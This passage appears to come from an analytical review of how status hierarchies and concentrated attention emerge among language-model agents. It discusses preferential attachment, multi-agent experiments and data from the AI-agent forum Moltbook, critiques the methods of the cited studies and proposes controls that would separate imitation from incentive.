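|---|---|---|
| Average utility, first family | 51.0 | 54.5 |
| Average utility, second family | 42.4 | 46.9 |
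| Average utility, agents without relatives | 42.9 | 47.6 |
| Effect of suggestions on authority | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Specialisation made every group better off and slightly narrowed the gaps between them. Ji and colleagues write that the utility rankings reversed between the two versions, but the groups' average utilities are in the same order in both. The first family had the highest average even with equal skills, although no rule favoured it over the second. Chance differences in the agents' preferences may explain its lead in both versions, since the two used matching random seeds.

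Skills had a larger effect on how kinship related to authority. With equal skills, agents that felt closer to their community tended to have more authority if they belonged to a family, but not if they had no relatives. With specialised skills, this difference disappeared. Even with equal skills, it became small and not statistically significant once the analysis accounted for how many suggestions each agent made. Kinship and closeness seem to have affected who gave advice more than whose advice others took.

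Each family had a different speciality, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of skill and family. Giving each family a mixture of all three specialities would separate them.

### How a few early links become many

Agents can also attract followers through preferential attachment, in which newcomers are more likely to link to agents that already have many links.

Suppose A and B start with one link each. Newcomers arrive one at a time and link to either A or B, with probability proportional to the number of links each already has. The first newcomer is equally likely to choose either. If it chooses A, then A has two links and B has one, so the next newcomer has a 67% chance of choosing A.

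Once there are 100 links in total, every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely. One of the two therefore has at least 75 links in about half of all runs, even though they started equal. If newcomers ignored the existing links, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 100,000 runs.

A head start also lasts. If A begins with three links and B with one, A's share of the links averages 75% across runs, however many newcomers arrive, and A ends up ahead in about seven out of eight runs. Average shares also stay constant in the yard-sale model, but in the link model the agent that falls behind keeps its links and usually gains more.

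Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, tested whether language models prefer to link to well-connected members of a network. They started with four connected members and let the network grow to 1,500. Each newcomer saw a random sample of 10 or 50 members and chose two, three or five of them. Versions of Gemini, ChatGPT, Llama and Claude made more than a million such choices, and all four consistently favoured members with more connections.

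In the simplest version, the prompt gave only each member's code name and number of connections. A model with no preference for popularity might still have used the number because it had no other useful information. The choices also had no consequences for the agent making them. The prompt told the model that it was joining a growing social network, where people often seek out popular members. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert expected models trained on human behaviour to reproduce such patterns.

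### Deciding whom to listen to

In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) gave agents a task for which connections mattered, either answering questions using evidence scattered among them or debating competing answers. At each of 100 steps, the program proposed pairs of agents. The sender wrote a message to persuade the receiver to connect, and the receiver decided how much text, discussion and reasoning effort to give it.

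The agents came in two types, which differed in their language model or their assigned role. The program chose which type would propose largely by how much communication each type already had. The type with more past communication therefore got more chances to add to it, whatever the agents preferred. Zhang and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that this feedback and the agents' decisions jointly shape the hierarchy. The hierarchy is an amplified lead, in the terms used earlier.

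Stronger models usually became more central than weaker ones from the same family, but an agent's role could matter more than its ability. When all agents used the same Gemini model, Explainers generally became more influential than Verifiers, and debaters who argued for an answer became more influential than those who argued against it. These gaps persisted when the less influential role had a stronger model. Zhang and Krishnamurthy use the term "glass-ceiling effect" for cases where agents stay on the margins despite being at least as capable as those in the centre.

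The way influence is measured probably contributes to the gap between roles. A type's score is the communication that others accept from it divided by the communication it accepts from others, which gives an advantage to an agent that ignores everyone. A Verifier has to read other agents' answers to check them, and this lowers its score.

A further experiment gives better evidence that central agents, which received more attention, also influenced other agents' answers. Zhang and Krishnamurthy kept the finished networks unchanged, ran five rounds of communication on each of 50 questions, and tracked how errors spread. False claims reached more of the network when they came from central agents than from peripheral ones, and accurate evidence from central agents also spread further.

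If the model's main theorem applies, each type's share of communication eventually settles at a single value, and starting connections do not matter in the long run. But the proof assumes that only one stable value exists. That assumption would fail in a network with a dividing line like the one in the two-agent economy with an advantage for the rich, where outcomes differed on either side of a 60–40 split. The experiments do not test whether starting connections matter, because every network starts with the same four unconnected agents, two of each type.

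### Attention on Moltbook

Moltbook is a much larger and less controlled setting. It is a forum like Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote, and humans are only supposed to watch. It opened on 28 January 2026 and, according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), soon had more than two million registered agents.

Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, collected 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments from the first 12 days of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of the upvotes. Upvotes were distributed more unequally than posts (Gini coefficients of 0.992 and 0.601), so differences in how much accounts posted cannot explain most of the concentration.

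The vote counts are hard to interpret because the data do not identify the voters. One post had 886,840 upvotes, about 59 for every account that Price and colleagues saw posting or commenting. Either most of the votes came from accounts that did nothing else visible, or some accounts voted many times. Attention was less concentrated by another measure. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions.

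The first quarter of accounts to post received an average of 1,692 upvotes, compared with 1.9 for the last quarter. The medians, which outliers affect less, were 21 and 1. Preferential attachment would produce this gap, but Price and colleagues point out that early accounts also had more days to collect votes and less competition, and may have had more skilled operators or help from the platform. Comparing the votes each post received in its first day would remove the difference in time, but not the other advantages.

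Few accounts stayed long enough to form a lasting hierarchy. The median time between an account's first and last visible action was 2.48 minutes. About 46% acted only once, which counts as a lifespan of zero, and only 24% stayed active for at least a day. When one account had commented on another's posts, the second also commented on the first's in only about 1% of cases, although missing comments may have lowered this figure.

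#### A small core

Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks*, analysed a larger sample of 39,924 users and 1,540,238 comments. They found a core of 343 accounts, or 0.9% of the total, by repeatedly removing the accounts with the fewest links. Each core account had comment links with at least 102 others in the core.

The paper says the core concentrates a large share of the network's connectivity. Links within the core can make up at most about a fifth of the network's roughly 575,000 one-way links, since 343 accounts all commenting on one another would produce only 117,306. The core could still be at one end of many other links. The network's fit to an ideal core and periphery was about 0.11, which the paper calls moderate. However, this measure is usually a correlation, and a correlation of 0.11 would be weak.

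*Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* also reports how much of the largest connected group remains when researchers delete accounts from the record. The table shows this as a share of the group's original size.

| Accounts deleted | At random | Most commented on | Commented on the most others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 10% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
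| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

Deleting the most popular 1% of accounts hardly affected the network. It depended more on accounts that commented widely, many of which may have had little influence. One account wrote 120,969 comments, nearly 8% of the total. Even if the data ran from Moltbook's opening to the end of March, that account must have averaged a comment about every 44 seconds, day and night.

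Busy accounts don't control communication between other agents the way a middleman does. Deleting these accounts breaks up the network of recorded comments, but agents on the real site could still read and answer one another's posts. The platform's operators have much more control because they can change which posts agents see.

#### The people behind the accounts

Differences between accounts may come from their owners, who can tell an agent to promote something and decide how often it runs and how much computing it uses. Sodano and colleagues say they do not know why some agents interact more than others. They suggest that training and instructions need not explain the difference, but their data do not include the instructions each agent received.

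Some Moltbook accounts may not have been agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes the platform as having no human users in the interaction loop. Price and colleagues are more cautious, citing a Reuters report of a security flaw that also suggested Moltbook did little or nothing to verify whether agents or people ran its accounts.

Price and colleagues also found signs of coordinated promotion. One title, in which an AI persona asked for help making its dream come true, appeared 413 times. Three of the ten largest topics consisted of commands for creating digital tokens. The owners of those accounts may have wanted money or publicity, so the hierarchy could reflect human incentives rather than the agents' own.

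### Attention without a reward

Most of these language-model agents had no reward of their own, so they were not self-interested in the sense used here. Upvotes don't benefit a Moltbook agent unless its instructions or owner make them matter, and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's newcomers gained nothing from popular contacts. The villagers had a utility score, but they weren't trained to raise it, and they shared the benefits with everyone in their community.

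Attention is power only if it changes what other agents can do, or at least what they choose. *Interaction Theater* (2026) found that 95% of Moltbook comments replied to posts rather than to other comments, and that 56% of these shared no words with the post, which is a reason to doubt that most comments reflect influence. An account can collect thousands of such comments without affecting what anyone thinks or does. Zhang and Krishnamurthy's experiment on the spread of errors comes closer to showing power, because agents changed their answers.

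### Hierarchies from human text

Price and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the inequality on Moltbook. The first is that language models may produce leaders and followers because their training text contains so much about both. The second is the platform's design, since visible vote counts and trending lists direct attention to posts that already have it. The third is that training makes models agreeable, so they rarely challenge popular accounts.

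Concentration alone can't settle the question. The newcomers who chose between A and B produced large inequalities without reading anything, by following a rule that favoured existing links. A forum that shows popular posts to more agents could have the same effect even if the agents commented at random.

The evidence for imitation is stronger where agents had no such rule and nothing to gain. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's models tended to choose well-connected members when the program showed them a random selection. Lee's agents favoured their own group before experience could have taught them to, which also suggests imitation.

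Ji and colleagues argue against one form of this explanation. They write that training models to be agreeable should make them cooperate with everyone, but the two families in their village largely kept apart. They also found similar patterns of authority in three language models, although the models seemed to reach them through different combinations of emotional and ethical judgement.

These points are evidence against agreeableness as the sole cause, but not against imitation. Human writing often describes families that help their own members and distrust others, and models trained on such writing could easily develop similar habits. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully exclude the influence of training data. The comparison between models is also questionable because several results for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini are identical to three decimal places, which is very unlikely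 for separate experiments and suggests a reporting error.

### Separating imitation from incentive

One control would make popular members less likely to answer questions. For example, a member with 20 connections might answer 5% of the questions it receives, while a member with two connections answers 50%. An agent whose goal is to get answers should choose the second member. If it correctly stated which member was more likely to answer but still chose the popular one, a likely explanation would be a pattern learned from its training text.

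In the village simulation, researchers could reward agents in some runs for each suggestion that other agents adopted, and penalize them for it in other runs. If the agents were pursuing rewards, they should give more advice when it was rewarded and less when it was penalized. Researchers could then repeat both versions with neutral labels instead of families and without the questions about respect and command. If a pattern disappeared when the familiar labels were removed, regardless of the rewards, that would suggest imitation.

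The strongest control would put reinforcement learners with random starting weights in the same village, since they would have no human text to imitate. They would need a simple way to send and answer suggestions. Researchers should run the experiment with pooled goods and again with private ownership, because pooling leaves agents little to compete for. If the learners followed leaders only when goods were private, while language-model agents did so under both rules, incentives would explain the learners' behaviour and imitation would better explain the language models' behaviour with pooled goods.

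On a forum like Moltbook, researchers could give randomly chosen new posts ten extra upvotes and hide the vote counts from half the agents. If the extra votes drew more attention only from agents that could see the counts, those agents would be responding to the counts themselves. If agents that couldn't see the counts also paid more attention to those posts, the forum's ranking of posts would be the likely cause. Repeating the test with simple programs that choose posts at random from the top of the feed would show how much the ranking alone concentrates attention.
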